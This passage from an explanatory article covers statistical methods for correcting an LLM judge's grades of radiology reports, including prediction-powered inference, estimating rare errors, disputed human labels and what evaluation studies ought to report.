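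One example is also not enough to measure how well the judge detects the error. Radiologists would have to read about 2,000 reports to collect ten. If the judge caught seven of those ten, the 95% interval for its detection rate would run from 35% to 93%. When the subset contains no disagreement, PPI treats the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases per system, one with a small error in each direction, and disclosing them.

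The judge can help find rare errors. Suppose 10,000 reports contain 50 wrong-side errors, and the judge flags 45 of them along with 5% of the other reports. Radiologists who read all 543 or so flagged reports will find 45 errors, while a random sample of that size would contain about three. They also need to sample the 9,457 unflagged reports, which contain the other five. If they read 500 of these and find no errors, as they would about three times in four, up to about 56 errors could remain. The total error rate could then be from 0.45% to about 1%.

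A hospital may only want to know whether the rate of unacceptable reports is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the judge flags 70% of unacceptable reports and 10% of acceptable ones. If exactly 5% of reports were unacceptable, the judge would flag 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 13% of all reports. If humans graded 200 reports, finding 10 unacceptable and 190 acceptable, and the judge graded 10,000 others, a system would pass only if the judge flagged fewer than about 9.4% of those. Even a flawless system would probably fail, because the judge would flag about 10% of its reports by mistake. With the 200 human grades alone, a system could pass with up to four unacceptable reports. A judge with many false alarms is therefore of little use for certifying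 that errors are rare.

### When radiologists dispute the grades

All these methods treat the human grade as correct. If the radiologists are too lenient, the correction makes the judge's total equally lenient, and the confidence interval does not reflect this.

Suppose accepting and rejecting are both reasonable for 20% of reports, perhaps because a draft mentions "possible pneumonia" for a faint shadow. If another 40% are clearly acceptable, a strict panel would accept 40% of all reports and a lenient panel would accept 60%. Both figures lie outside the PPI++ interval of 50% ± 5.7 points. Grading more reports would narrow the interval but would not show which panel is right.

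Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, using simulations and toxicity ratings of online comments. They recommend giving raters an explicit option for cases where more than one answer is reasonable. Raters who had to choose one answer often hid their doubt. The estimated share of toxic comments doubled when they assumed that 5% of the "not toxic" or "hard to say" answers came from raters who would also have accepted "toxic".

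They also recommend collecting several ratings per item and comparing the full spread of human answers, rather than the majority vote, with the judge's. In their simulations, going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change. In the toxicity study, choosing a judge by the usual agreement measure could yield one whose decisions matched people's 34% less often than the best judge's.

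The radiologists should first adjudicate any disagreements that have a right answer. The evaluator could then use PPI to estimate the shares of radiology reports that are clearly acceptable, clearly unacceptable and disputed.

### What to report

Published studies often omit the details readers need to check such an estimate. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026) reviewed eight studies, none of which reported its prompts in full. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* assessed 23 studies against TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for medical studies of language models. Many omitted details of the data and prompts, and few shared code.

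Guidelines for older medical AI, such as CLAIM for imaging, do not fully fit language models. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* attributes this to outputs that can change between runs and test data that may have been part of the model's training data. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* finds TRIPOD-LLM and three other guidelines insufficient for medical summaries, so it adds a checklist for that task. It cites a review in which only 7% of studies tested a model on outside data and 3% assessed patient safety.

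None of these guidelines was written mainly for correcting a judge's grades, so the following list combines their concerns with the checklists by Arawjo and Fiedler. A report of such an evaluation should state:

- the exact versions of the judge and the tested systems, with full prompts, settings and number of runs
- where the cases came from, and whether any of the models may have seen them in training
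- what the radiologists and the judge each checked the reports against
- how the evaluator chose the subset, how many reports it contains from each system, and whether anyone used it to adjust the judge
- who the radiologists were, what they were asked, how far they agreed and how they handled disputed cases
- the judge's pass rates on accepted and rejected reports, separately for each system and with confidence intervals
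- the raw and corrected results, the method of correction, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers
- the number of dangerous errors of each type, and for types that nobody saw, the highest rate that the sample cannot rule out
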